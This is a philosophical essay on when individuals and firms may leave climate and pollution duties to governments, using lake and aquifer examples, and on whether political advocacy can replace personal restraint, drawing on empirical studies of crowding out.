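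Broome's account of governments faces a different objection. In *Climate Matters for Future People*, Bou-Habib argues that Broome gives too little importance to later generations because he treats the future effects of a government's climate policy as a matter of goodness, not justice. If Bou-Habib is right, governments owe future people more than Broome thinks, and their inaction is worse, but nothing Broome asks of individuals would shift to the state.

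### When nobody has settled the shares

A firm may accept all this and still complain that nobody has told it how much waste it may discharge. Immanuel Kant thought that such uncertainty was a basic reason for having a state. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein 2009) explains Kant's argument, which is mostly about property. Suppose two neighbours disagree in good faith about where one's land ends and the other's begins. Neither has to yield as a matter of right, because one private person's judgement can't be a law for another. Kant thought this problem would arise "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be", and more knowledge wouldn't remove it, because a general principle doesn't determine where a particular boundary lies. Only public institutions that act in everyone's name can give an answer that binds both neighbours.

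The argument has some force in the case of the lake. Suppose each of the five firms discharges 100 tonnes a year and the lake can safely absorb 200 in total. Equal shares would give each firm 40 tonnes, but firms that differ in size or history could defend other divisions, and no firm has the authority to impose its choice on the other four.

Kant held that people who feud without a state do each other no wrong by feuding, but do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain stateless. He also held that they may force one another to leave that condition. His argument therefore supports a stricter duty to seek rules than the imperfect duty Johnson assigned to his herders.

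The argument is much less useful as a defence of unlimited discharge. Under it, a firm may not fix the other firms' shares, but it can still limit its own. A firm that goes on discharging 100 tonnes while it waits for a decision is already acting on its own judgement that it may use half the lake's capacity, and it is imposing that judgement on the other four firms and the town. Kant also thought that people have a right to their own bodies before any state exists, so if the waste makes people in the town ill, the firm can't treat their illness as a boundary dispute.

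Hickey (2023), in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*, works out what people might owe before anyone has settled how to share the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without dangerous climate change. This capacity is scarce, and nobody owns it. He derives one possible limit from John Locke, who thought everyone has a right to the means of secure survival. Under this limit, while others lack those means, a person may use only what her own secure survival requires, unless she shares the benefits of any further use with them. Hickey derives a more generous limit from Kant, under which each person may use enough to direct her own life, provided everyone else can do the same.

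In one of Hickey's examples, A doesn't have enough to survive securely, C has more than survival requires but no more than Kant would allow, and D has far more than either limit. The Lockean view requires both C and D to give something up, while the Kantian view requires only D to do so. People in C's position therefore need to know which theory is right, but people in D's position don't. Hickey thinks that most affluent people today are more like D, and that no plausible principle would let an average American use more than thirty times as much of this capacity as an average Bangladeshi.

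Because the limits are vague, Hickey proposes that nobody may exceed the top of the defensible range. If no reasonable way of dividing the lake would give a firm more than 60 tonnes, it should cut its discharge by at least 40 tonnes now, and later rules might require more. This improves on Schulz's point that a firm may know it owes *some* cut, because it puts a figure on the minimum. But the ceiling can't replace a law, because if all five firms cut back only to 60 tonnes, the lake would still receive 300 tonnes, 100 more than it can absorb.

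Hickey accepts that nobody is yet permitted to enforce these limits by law. But he thinks people who exceed them wrong others by taking what those others are entitled to, and that a later government could perhaps tax them for it retroactively. On this view, the wrong doesn't depend on whether one person's emissions change the climate, which challenges premise 3. A defender of the premise can reply that if someone else would have used the same capacity anyway, one person's restraint doesn't help the victims. It only changes whom they have a complaint against, though that may matter morally.

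Other philosophers have tried to say how much people must cut their emissions. Baatz (2016) defends a duty not to exceed one's fair share, as far as others can reasonably demand this. According to Hickey, Baatz thinks people must at least give up emissions that have no moral weight or for which there is an adequate substitute. Hickey finds this too lenient, because even a luxury gives pleasure, which has some moral weight. What counts as adequate is also unclear. A hybrid car might replace a jeep in a Florida city, but perhaps not on mountain tracks in Colorado. *A Kantian Justification of Fair Shares Climate Ethics and Imperfect Duties* (2026) defends a simpler standard, an imperfect duty to restrict one's emissions to an equal share. People can adopt that standard for themselves today, but by Kant's own reasoning they can't impose it on neighbours who have a reasonable case for a different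 one.

So the lack of settled shares leaves the exact amount open without removing the duty. It may also mean that no amount of private effort is quite right. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Lucy Allais, in which a well-off person meets a beggar in a state that fails to guarantee a minimum income. He may starve if she refuses to help, but even if she gives generously, he still depends on her goodwill. He is entitled to an income that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill, and only an institution can give him that.

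Williams concludes that people who take part in unjust systems, including ones that destabilise the climate, can't claim to be innocent, however hard they try. He concedes that this view could lead to hand-wringing. It also gives a well-off person little help in deciding what to do. Nothing she gives a beggar will meet his claim against the state, but he would still rather have a meal than go without.

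### When the division excuses an individual

Together, these arguments suggest that a person can properly leave a moral aim to an institution when three conditions hold. The institution must exist and have the aim among its tasks. It must perform that task tolerably well. And the person must uphold it, at least by obeying its rules, paying their share of its costs and not working to disable it. The second condition can't require perfection, or nobody would ever be excused, but it does require more than a department that is responsible for the task in name only.

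A taxpayer might live in a country with a working welfare state, declare all her income, pay what she owes and vote for parties that will keep the system going. She could then spend £1,000 on piano lessons for her daughter without first asking whether a poorer family could make better use of the money, because the tax system already provides for that family's claim on her. Nagel and Scheffler wanted to protect this freedom. Murphy might ask for more, but even he allows that a good institution reduces what each person has to do.

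Her excuse covers poverty at home, which her government has the task of relieving, but not poverty in countries where no effective institution has taken on the job. She would lose it if she hid half her income abroad, since she would then be relying on a system she was helping to underfund. The excuse also doesn't cover every case the system misses. If the welfare office loses her neighbour's file and he has nothing to eat that weekend, she can't refuse to help him on the grounds that relieving hunger is the government's job.

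Suppose a firm discharges a new solvent into the lake. The country has a competent environment agency, but no law covers this chemical and nobody has told the agency to control it. Because the agency doesn't have the task, it can't be performing it even tolerably. The firm may say that it would welcome and obey a rule, but that doesn't excuse it. The taxpayer is excused because her taxes already pay for poverty relief, and she wouldn't be if she had only promised to pay once somebody introduced a tax.

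The firm may still argue that it would face ruin or be replaced by its rivals, but a general appeal to the proper role of government supports neither argument. The firm's position would change if the agency set and enforced a limit of 40 tonnes for each firm, with good evidence that the lake could absorb the total. A firm that kept to the limit could then reasonably leave the agency to judge how much the lake can absorb.

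## What falls back on individuals when government fails to act

A firm can't leave a new solvent to an agency that has no authority over it, and a citizen can't leave a danger to a government that ignores it. But losing an excuse doesn't tell either of them what to do next. Stephen Gardiner's model of delegated responsibility suggests an order in which to try things. In outline, Gardiner, in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, reasons as follows:

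1. Individuals have moral and political responsibilities.
2. They can meet some of these alone, but can meet others adequately only by acting together.
3. They therefore authorise institutions to act in their name.
4. If they have authorised no institution to deal with a problem, responsibility for it stays with them.
5. If an institution takes on the problem and fails, responsibility returns to them. They must then repair the institution or find another way, usually by creating a new one.

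Delegating in this sense is like hiring a nurse for an elderly mother. If the nurse stops coming, the son who hired her can complain to the agency or find someone else, and he may have to look after his mother himself that evening. Her care is still his concern, even though he arranged for someone else to provide it.

Gardiner imagines a terrorist attack that wipes out San Francisco's security forces. People in nearby Sacramento would expect the city and state governments to restore order, and then the federal government. If they all failed, citizens would have to press them to do their job and, if that was hopeless, set up replacements. Meanwhile, citizens must not obstruct good efforts or profit from the disorder, for instance by sending in looters. Patrolling the streets with a rifle comes last, because uncoordinated patrols would demand a great deal and achieve little. Gardiner would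 expect it only of people who could make a real difference when every better option had failed. Still, he doesn't find it absurd as a stopgap, since earthquake plans often assume that residents will have to cope alone at first.

This order suits people who could help but did not cause the danger. Polluters add to the danger, as looters do, and Gardiner rules out looting from the start. Cutting one's own pollution is like not looting if that pollution does harm, and more like patrolling alone if it does none. The model therefore can't refute step 4 of the deferral argument without evidence against premise 2. But it makes step 5 more demanding, because a citizen whose appeals to government fail still has more to do. Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations*, also asks what individuals should do to take up their states' slack, and sees no reason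 why their obligations must pass through a state first.

### Voters who give a narrow mandate

Gardiner puts most of the blame for failed climate policy on political leaders, who accepted the task and acted as if they could perform it. In *The delegated authority model misused as a strategy of disengagement*, De Smet, Peeters and Sterckx (2016) object that citizens never properly handed the task over. Voters in rich countries give politicians the impression that they will punish them for costly climate measures. A minister who expects to lose office for signing an ambitious treaty has a narrow mandate, even if most voters say that climate change is the government's job.

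The philosopher Simon Caney warns against calling such a treaty infeasible when people are simply unwilling to adopt it. De Smet and colleagues accept this for a political community as a whole, since voters and representatives could adopt a stronger policy together. But they add that feasibility is a matter of degree and depends on who has to act. A policy that is feasible for the whole community may be much less feasible for representatives whose voters oppose it. Voters who withhold a mandate therefore can't put all the blame on the people they elected. At the very least, they must vote for parties that explicitly advocate strong climate policies.

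This is a good reply to a voter who demands action and then votes against any party that would raise fuel prices, but it is less convincing as a general explanation. De Smet and colleagues themselves cite survey research that found strong public support for unilateral climate policy, though this had not led to widespread support for politicians who prioritized it. Gardiner calls his explanation for such a gap obliviousness. People may care about later generations, but markets and governments with short election cycles barely reflect that concern.

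The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If voters are the obstacle, they can vote differently at the next election. If institutions are the obstacle, people could vote well for years with little effect. Gardiner therefore proposes a global constitutional convention on protecting future generations, similar to the one that met in Philadelphia in 1787 to replace a weak central government. He rejects the charge that this would mean a world government, because the convention would decide what institutions to create and how to limit their powers.

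The objection also leaves out citizens who voted for a strong policy and lost. They gave the right mandate, so the failure isn't their fault, but on Gardiner's model the unfinished task returns to them as well.

### Duties that need no delegation

Gardiner's model describes how responsibility passes between people and institutions, but deliberately leaves open why people have it. One possible source is what Rawls called the natural duty of justice. This duty binds people whether or not they have promised or joined anything. It requires them to support just institutions and to help establish missing ones, at least when they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. Rawls didn't specify how great a burden is too great.

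The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that individuals have these obligations because they are connected through shared social and economic processes. She sees political institutions as tools for meeting such obligations rather than their origin. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses the clothing trade as its example. A single American retailer may buy from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and workers at the far end of the chain may face abuse and earn less than the legal minimum. No shopper or retailer intends this, but all of them help keep the system going. Young argues that they therefore share a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only through collective action.

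Young considers power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act collectively when working out what each person or organisation should do. A large retailer can put pressure on factory owners, so it should do more than one shopper. A shopper who benefits from cheap clothes and belongs to an active students' union should do more than one who can barely afford a coat. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, objects that power matters even for people outside the system. If a group could greatly reduce child prostitution in another country, it seems wrong to excuse its members because they never took part in the trade. This objection is convincing and suggests that the ability to help can create responsibility, as well as affect how much of it someone has.

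Caney distinguishes first-order responsibilities, such as cutting one's emissions, from second-order responsibilities to make sure that others do their part. In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney 2016), he lists six responses to people who default on their responsibilities. We could settle for a weaker target, take on the defaulters' share, accept harmful side effects on third parties, let victims impose burdens on the defaulters, give up other moral ideals, or change incentives so that fewer people default.

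Caney thinks the right response depends on how much power a person has and whether she already has less than she is entitled to. A lawyer can bring a case, and an economist can publicise how much governments spend on fossil fuel subsidies. In 2013 they spent $548 billion, of which only 8 per cent reached the poorest fifth of people. Timing matters too, because it is easier to change a policy when a treaty is about to expire or a power station needs replacing.

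### Campaign, copy the rules or help the victims

On these views, people should help build institutions, but someone with one free evening a week still has to choose how to spend it. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps distinguished three possible duties for individuals: promoting collective action, mimicking it by doing what a fair scheme would have required of them, and directly protecting the people at risk. For climate change, she ranks promotion first because collective action is fairer, more efficient and more effective. In *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, Cripps (2020) now includes the other two under promotion. Someone who gives up meat, for example, may strengthen a movement or signal that she would accept stricter laws.

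Cripps mainly advises people to act with others who are motivated and to do what the group still needs. She imagines 50 people stranded on an island before a storm, with 20 would-be rescuers on the mainland. One big boat is the best option in most weather, but only small boats will work in some conditions. A mechanic might be most useful repairing the big boat, but if everyone else is already heading for it, the mechanic should prepare a small one. Cripps admits that comparing every campaign could take more time than a person can reasonably spare, so people may have to rely on existing organisations to do much of the comparison.

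Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, asks less of individuals. He starts from a carbon budget of about a trillion tonnes in total for a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Humanity had already emitted half of that. If governments are likely to enforce such a budget, anyone who emits freely before they do leaves less for everyone else, so fairness can require restraint before any law exists. But if governments probably won't enforce it, there is no shared budget to divide fairly, and Maltais thinks one person's cuts would achieve nothing of moral importance.

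He judges effective action unlikely and concludes that people are obliged to do only what demands little of them. Voting green qualifies because it takes little effort and supports policies that impose larger burdens only when everyone has to share them. He also accepts a duty to make cuts that require no sacrifice or almost none.

De Smet and colleagues answer the worry that one vote is futile by appealing to Parfit's point about small chances. But the same reasoning can support an evening of canvassing, if canvassing is more likely to help relative to the effort it takes. Maltais grants that other political action can be more effective than voting. His argument therefore supports matching effort to the chance of success, but it doesn't show that voting is enough.

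### An aquifer in three stages

Suppose 900 small farms and one large estate pump water from an aquifer that rain barely refills. They can take another 100 million cubic metres before seawater seeps in and ruins a fishing village's wells. Each farm pumps 25,000 cubic metres a year and the estate pumps 2.5 million, for a total of 25 million. Switching to crops that need no pumping would take two years, during which pumping would fall steadily to zero and use 25 million cubic metres. The switch must therefore begin within three years to save the wells. Nobody will take water that a neighbour leaves, because everyone already pumps as much as they can use.

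Nina owns one of the small farms. If she halves her pumping today, she delays the deadline by about seventeen and a half hours. If the estate halves its pumping, the delay is eleven weeks, and if everyone does, it is four years.

**The government is acting, but slowly.** It has introduced a bill that would start the switch in two years, which leaves a year to spare. On Gardiner's model, the government is still doing the job delegated to it, so Nina should urge it on and not obstruct it. De Smet and colleagues would have her vote for a party that supports the bill and accept the burdens it will place on her. Rawls's duty also requires her to support the bill if it is just. She can meet what Caney calls a second-order responsibility by persuading neighbours who trust her more than they trust officials. Young would expect more from the estate's owner, who profits most and can get a meeting with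 the minister, and from the farmers' union. Cripps would have Nina help whichever part of the campaign is short of people.

Maltais's argument requires the most restraint at this stage. Because the law is likely, the farms are already using up a water budget that they will soon have to share, and two more years of unrestricted pumping will use half of it. If Nina waters a large lawn as well as her crops, she should stop watering the lawn now. She could also start keeping to the limits in the draft bill now.

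A new government withdraws the bill and rules out any law for its five-year term. On Gardiner's model, Nina's responsibility now returns to her. She should try to change the government's mind, work to replace it at the next election, and look for another way to protect the village. De Smet and colleagues would still require her to vote, but the election will come too late unless the farmers delay the harm.

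They could do this with a voluntary scheme. If farms responsible for two-thirds of the pumping halved their use at once, the aquifer would last until the next government could begin the switch. That would take 667 small farms, or 567 and the estate. The estate's decision matters as much as the decisions of a hundred farmers, which supports Young's emphasis on power. Cripps would have Nina help recruit the farms, and Caney would ask who could offer the others an incentive to join. Rawls's duty also covers the scheme if its terms are just and joining isn't too great a burden. If recruitment goes badly, helping the villagers directly, perhaps by paying for storage tanks, becomes a better use of the money.

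If neither a law nor a successful scheme is likely, Maltais's argument no longer requires burdensome restraint from Nina, though she must still vote and save water where doing so is almost no burden. It is odd that her duty to save water should shrink as the villagers' danger grows. The argument would also let an estate escape its duty of fairness by lobbying successfully against the bill, since defeating the bill would make enforcement unlikely. Maltais could avoid this by adding that nobody is excused by a failure they helped to cause. Apart from fairness, the estate would still have a reason to cut back, because eleven extra weeks could matter to the village.

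**No competent government exists.** Suppose instead that the aquifer lies under disputed land where no state can enforce a law. In Gardiner's terms, nobody has delegated the problem, so responsibility never left the farmers. Rawls's duty to further just arrangements applies directly, and Young would say the farmers already owe the villagers fair treatment because the pumping connects the two groups. Nina should help create a body that both groups accept, with meters and penalties. Cripps would have her start with whichever farmers and villagers are willing, and Caney would build on institutions that already work, such as a fishing cooperative. Gunnemyr's objection also applies to outsiders, such as a visiting hydrologist whose survey could settle how much water is left.

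A duty to vote is of little use here. Maltais says that people have no obligation to engage in advocacy if they have no easy way to do it, so he might ask Nina only to sign a petition. Mimicking also becomes harder, because without a draft bill she can't tell what her share would be.

### Telling delay from failure

Governments rarely announce that they have failed, and a minister may go on promising the water bill for years, so Nina needs to know when to stop waiting. The simplest test is to compare the date when the rules will realistically take effect with the last date when they would still work. A law that starts in two years is slow but adequate. If it slips to four years, the government has failed the village and the responsibility returns to citizens. This holds even if the minister is sincere, though sincerity affects how much we should blame the minister.

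Delay can also make later action less likely. Maltais points out that while governments wait, people build more equipment that depends on fossil fuels, and rapid emissions cuts become more expensive. Farmers who spend the next two years sinking deeper wells will have more to lose from the bill and more reason to oppose it.

Gardiner describes several signs that a government or other powerful body is evading a problem. It may keep postponing deadlines until after its current leaders leave office, sign voluntary agreements with weak enforcement, or promote "shadow solutions" that look like progress and draw attention away from better ones. One missed deadline is weak evidence of evasion, but a minister who replaces binding limits with a pledge and then postpones the pledge is probably evading the problem.

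De Smet and colleagues use tests of legitimacy from Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. One is how well an institution's actions match the goals it has set itself. The United Nations climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but emissions rose rapidly for two decades after states adopted it. Another test is whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better, since a disappointing institution may still be the best one available. Citizens don't have to abandon an institution to look for something better, and Gardiner would let people support both the UN talks and the convention he proposes.

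Such tests are easier to apply when someone publishes regular measurements. Caney suggests using reviews that governments have already accepted, such as the "global stocktake" that the Paris Agreement requires every five years from 2023. Before each review, campaigners could rank governments by how ambitious their promises are and how well they have kept them. Nina's neighbours could likewise use yearly readings of the water level, and agree in advance on the reading at which they will stop waiting for the minister.

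### How much a person has to give up

People could use Rawls's phrase "too much cost" to excuse almost anything if each of them decides what it means. Cripps provisionally proposes that nobody has to accept a serious interference with a central human interest, even a temporary one. She wouldn't require a person to break a leg or spend weeks away from young children. Within that limit, Nina could still do a lot, including giving up evenings, money and her lawn. She probably doesn't have to lose the farm if her family depends on it, but the estate could leave some of its fields dry without putting anyone's livelihood at risk.

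Cripps thinks the limit might be higher for people who help cause the harm, or in an emergency as serious as a war. Like Karnein, she doesn't lower the limit when others fail to do their share. If the estate's owner refuses to fund the campaign, Nina may have to give more than her fair share, up to the limit.

Maltais would lower the limit when success is unlikely. He is right that people need not ruin themselves for a hopeless cause, but a low chance of success doesn't always make a cause hopeless. Suppose a year of Nina's work would raise the chance of saving the village's wells by one in a thousand. If 3,000 people depend on those wells, the expected benefit equals securing clean water for three of them. Many people would give up an evening a week to do that, but few would sell a farm.

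## Whether seeking rules can stand in for restraint

If Nina gives up an evening a week to campaign for the water bill, she may feel that she has done her share and can go on pumping as before. Step 5 of the deferral argument, that seeking and obeying rules is enough, supports her. The symmetry objection, which Freiman pressed against defenders of the argument, is that anyone who calls her own restraint too small to matter has to explain why her political action isn't too small as well. If Nina thinks it pointless to halve her pumping because that gains the village only seventeen and a half hours, her campaigning may be just as pointless, since one letter rarely changes a minister's mind and one vote almost never decides an election.

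In *What's the Harm in Climate Change?*, Godoy (2017) argues that a state could defend its own emissions as Sinnott-Armstrong defended the Sunday drive. The state could say that it can't stop global warming alone, that pursuing economic growth is ordinary government business, and that nobody can trace a particular typhoon to a particular country. The US State Department used similar reasoning in 2014 about Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline extension for Canadian crude oil, when it concluded that approving or rejecting any one such project was unlikely to have much effect on how much oil was extracted. If a citizen urges her government to cut emissions but excuses her own as too small to count, the government can answer her with the same excuse.

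The comparison works best for small states, because Sinnott-Armstrong already holds a few of the largest ones responsible. A minister in Luxembourg could repeat the driver's argument almost word for word. The pipeline excuse, however, depended on the assumption that the oil would reach refineries by another route, not on the state's size. A government that relies on this factual claim about the oil market needs evidence for it.

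### What one vote is worth

The usual reply appeals to the expected effect of a vote. Freiman's figure for the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election is one in 60 million. Suppose one candidate promises a climate law that would prevent 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. If that candidate's victory guaranteed the law, one vote would prevent 33 tonnes on average. Presidents often fail to pass what they promise, but even if the law had only a one in ten chance of passing, the vote would prevent 3.3 tonnes on average. Someone would save about as much by going seven years without a weekly drive that burns a gallon of petrol.

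The result depends on the assumptions. In a state that always votes the same way, the chance of deciding the election might be one in a billion, which would make the vote worth about five months of Sunday drives. The voter may also be wrong about which candidate has the better policy. If she picks the right one only 60 per cent of the time, the votes that do harm cancel most of the good, and her 3.3 tonnes shrink to about 0.7, which gives her a reason to spend time on voting well. Even at these lower values, a vote can be worth casting when it will almost certainly not change who wins.

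The same reply also supports restraint, which is a problem for step 5. Kagan's argument about the butcher has the same form. If small chances count, the Sunday drive has an expected harm, so the driver has some reason to stay at home. If they don't count, she has no more reason to vote than to give up the drive. Inefficacy by itself is therefore no reason to favour politics over restraint.

A defender of step 5 can still argue that a voter in a closely fought state achieves in a few hours what would take seven years of giving up Sunday drives, and that a good canvasser may do better still. I think this is right as advice about where to put extra effort, but it doesn't show that politics can *replace* restraint. People have to choose between the two only when one uses up time or money that the other needs. Al Gore had to choose when he flew to give talks, and so does a firm that can afford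 a filter or a campaign but not both. The Sunday driver doesn't have to choose, because voting takes her only a few hours every few years and giving up the drive would free an afternoon for canvassing.

Godoy similarly argues that people should both cut their own emissions and press their governments to act, since it would be best for the atmosphere if everybody cut back as soon as possible. If individuals leave this to governments and governments don't act, nobody is responsible for doing anything.

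### Can restraint get in the way of laws?

The case for separating private restraint from the campaign for rules would be stronger if restraint damaged the campaign. Psychologists and economists have tested a version of Sinnott-Armstrong's worry about complacency, which they call crowding out.

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments in Japan. Respondents who first ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken at home were less likely to support a higher national carbon tax. Werfel attributes this to the list making people feel that enough progress had been made. But the respondents had already saved the energy, so the checklist changed only what they were thinking about. The result is therefore better evidence that reminding people of their energy savings reduces support for the tax than that saving energy does.

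Weak policies may crowd out strong ones in a similar way. In six experiments published in 2019, participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a tonne. Some could also choose a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. This one would automatically enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. The table shows how many people supported the tax in several comparisons from these experiments. In the last two rows, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge.

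| Participants | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people who read more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people who read more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people who read the same, with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

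The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies at once. The effect was also easy to remove. In the last experiment, 60 per cent of people supported the tax after considering the nudge, compared with 72 per cent of those who had also learned how little the nudge would achieve.

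The choices in these experiments were hypothetical and concerned nudges, which governments apply to other people, rather than restraint that people exercise themselves. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a driver who stays at home will lose interest in politics. They are more relevant to a campaigner who is tempted to offer politicians an easy alternative.

Firms can offer such alternatives too. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so one firm that fits a filter is less likely to forestall a law than five firms that announce a joint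 pledge. Forestalling a law isn't always bad, because a voluntary scheme may achieve as much with less bureaucracy. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay matters a great deal if, as with the aquifer, rules introduced after a certain date would be too late.

### Later and more reassuring results

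Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated Werfel's checklist in the United States, with 3,182 people after exclusions. One group ticked which of 13 energy-saving actions they took. A second group also wrote about how the actions related to their values, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated a carbon tax of $50 a tonne in their own state. Half read a description that stressed the tax's cost to individuals, about $60 a month for the average consumer, and the rest read one that put the cost on industry.

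Ticking boxes beforehand crowded out support for the tax when the cost fell on individuals, lowering it by 0.16 standard deviations relative to the control group. This is a small difference. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the control group would be more supportive only about 55 per cent of the time. Many of the box-tickers felt the tax was unfair because they were already doing a lot. Support didn't fall among people who had written about their values, or when industry would pay.

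In a second experiment, with 1,599 people, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Pooling the two experiments gives a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Sparkman and colleagues also asked some participants in the second experiment more searching questions about how their actions reflected their values, their identity and their views on how others should live. Of those who answered these questions, 57 per cent supported the tax, compared with just under 50 per cent of the control group and 45 per cent of those who only ticked boxes. Such differences could decide a close referendum. But the participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and they rated an imaginary tax just after a writing exercise.

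Other studies since 2017 have had mixed results. In a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture, according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?* summarises three surveys of 5,935 Americans in total. Reminders of past actions made people feel that they had done enough, but didn't make them less willing to act collectively. The reminders increased support for a carbon tax on companies and had no effect on support for one on individuals. Researchers reported in 2025 that, in Australia and Iran, reading about individual solutions didn't reduce people's support for systemic ones.

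Most of these experiments changed only what people had read or were thinking about, but in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, Lacasse (2017) randomly assigned 125 people either to adopt a new green habit of their choice for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Those who adopted a habit were more likely to contact their senator about climate change, though the habit had little direct effect on their support for climate policies. The sample is small, but this is the most direct of these tests of whether restraint makes people less willing to act politically, and Lacasse found no sign that it does.

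Crowding out therefore seems real but usually small, and it depends heavily on how people present restraint. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing private actions as steps towards a higher goal. Nina can save water and tell her neighbours that the village still needs the bill.

### Campaigners who don't hold back

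Restraint can also help a campaign by making the campaigner more believable. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber asked 3,646 people in the United States to imagine a talk in which a leading climate researcher urged his audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Somebody then asked about the researcher's own home, which was modest with efficient appliances in one version and large with a high energy bill in the other.

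His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one, on a scale from −1 to +1. The effect on support for his policies was much smaller. With the large house, support for five of the six policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale. The difference for renewable energy, the most popular policy, could have been due to chance.

Every version mentioned the researcher's energy use, so we can't tell whether the modest house raised support for his policy or the large one lowered it. He had also just told his audience to save energy at home, so a high bill contradicted his advice. A campaigner who asks only for a tax might lose less support. Attari and colleagues add that survey opinions may not lead to political action, and that legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion.

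They also tested, with 1,772 people, whether an advocate could regain lost credibility. A researcher who had once used a lot of energy became credible again after cutting back. Installing efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat to use less energy restored his credibility about as well as moving to a smaller house with solar panels. An advocate may need to show some restraint to be credible, but these results are no evidence that drastic sacrifices would help more.

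### Paying for pollution with politics

An agent might accept that it ought to hold back but claim that its campaigning makes up for not doing so. The deferral argument instead denies that the agent ever owed restraint. If Nina never owed restraint, she has nothing to make up for, and how much she campaigns need not depend on how much she pumps. But if she uses her campaign to offset a wrong, the more she pumps, the more it has to achieve.

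On the lake, a firm without a filter withholds 1 million a year from each of the other four, or 4 million in total. A law would take each of those four from 0 to +2 million a year, a total gain of 8 million. If the firm's campaign affects only whether the law is in force next year, it has to raise the chance by 50 percentage points to do the others as much good as a filter would. But if there would otherwise be no law for 20 years, the law is worth 160 million to them, and raising its chance by 2.5 points matches one year's filter. An early campaign for lasting rules might manage that, but endorsing a bill that is already certain to pass offsets nothing.

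Even a successful campaign may not count in full towards making up for the firm's waste, because the firm already had a duty to seek rules. If I owe you £100 for a coat and have also borrowed £100 from you, I can't settle both debts with the same £100. Only campaigning beyond what the firm already owed can make up for its waste. Johnson's imperfect duty doesn't specify how much campaigning the firm owes, so a firm that does its own accounting will be tempted to count every meeting with a minister as more than its duty required.

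It also matters who suffers in the meantime. If I contaminate your well, I can't make up for it by campaigning for a clean water law, even if the law saves a hundred other wells. I have to get you clean water, or at least something you agree to accept instead. The same is true of a firm whose waste makes townspeople ill this year.

Offsetting is easier to defend for greenhouse gases, because a tonne that a law prevents would have done about as much harm as a tonne from a car. But a vote that prevents 3.3 tonnes on average will almost certainly prevent nothing, and the driver's emissions will still be in the air. Anyone who agrees with Broome that we owe it to others not to harm them has a reason to prefer a more reliable option, such as not driving or paying for an offset that works.

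### When advocacy can count

Advocacy can still replace some restraint, particularly where restraint is burdensome or others would largely undo its effect. Whether a particular campaign does so depends on what rules it seeks, whether it has a chance of success, what the advocate gives up for it, what else the advocate lobbies for, and how the advocate behaves while waiting for the rules.

The advocate should ask for a rule that an official could draft and an inspector could enforce, and the rule should bind the advocate too. A firm that says only "We welcome sensible regulation" can oppose every bill for years by saying that it isn't sensible. A firm that calls for a fine of 2.5 million on every firm without a filter, starting next January, would find it much harder to back out.

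An advocate should also put money or effort into its campaign in proportion to what it gains by not holding back. If a firm at the lake gains 2 million a year by having no filter and spends only 20,000 on a speech in favour of the fine, it profits every year that the fine isn't adopted, so it has a motive to campaign badly. Spending more isn't valuable in itself, and a well-timed phone call may do more than a month of advertisements. But if the firm gains nothing overall from delay, we have less reason to doubt that it wants the law. An ordinary voter gains so little from her pollution that an informed vote and a few evenings of campaigning may be enough.

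We then have to count everything else the advocate does in politics. If a firm spends 100,000 on supporting the fine and gives 500,000 to a trade association that fights it, the firm opposes the fine. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that we should also count voluntary pledges if a firm uses them to argue against legislation.

The campaign must have some chance of bringing in rules while they can still help, though it doesn't have to be a good chance if a lot is at stake. But when the new government has ruled out a water law for five years and the wells will run dry in three, Nina can't excuse her pumping by writing to the minister. She should find a better campaign, such as the voluntary scheme, or put her effort into saving water and helping the villagers.

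Finally, the advocate should start following the proposed rule before it is adopted, unless doing so would ruin the advocate or hand the activity to someone more dangerous. The purpose of a higher fuel tax, for example, is to make people drive less, so following it early means driving as little as one would if it were already in force. That is more reasonable to expect than a voluntary payment to the treasury, so Sinnott-Armstrong's point that nobody need pay such a tax early is a weaker objection than it seems.

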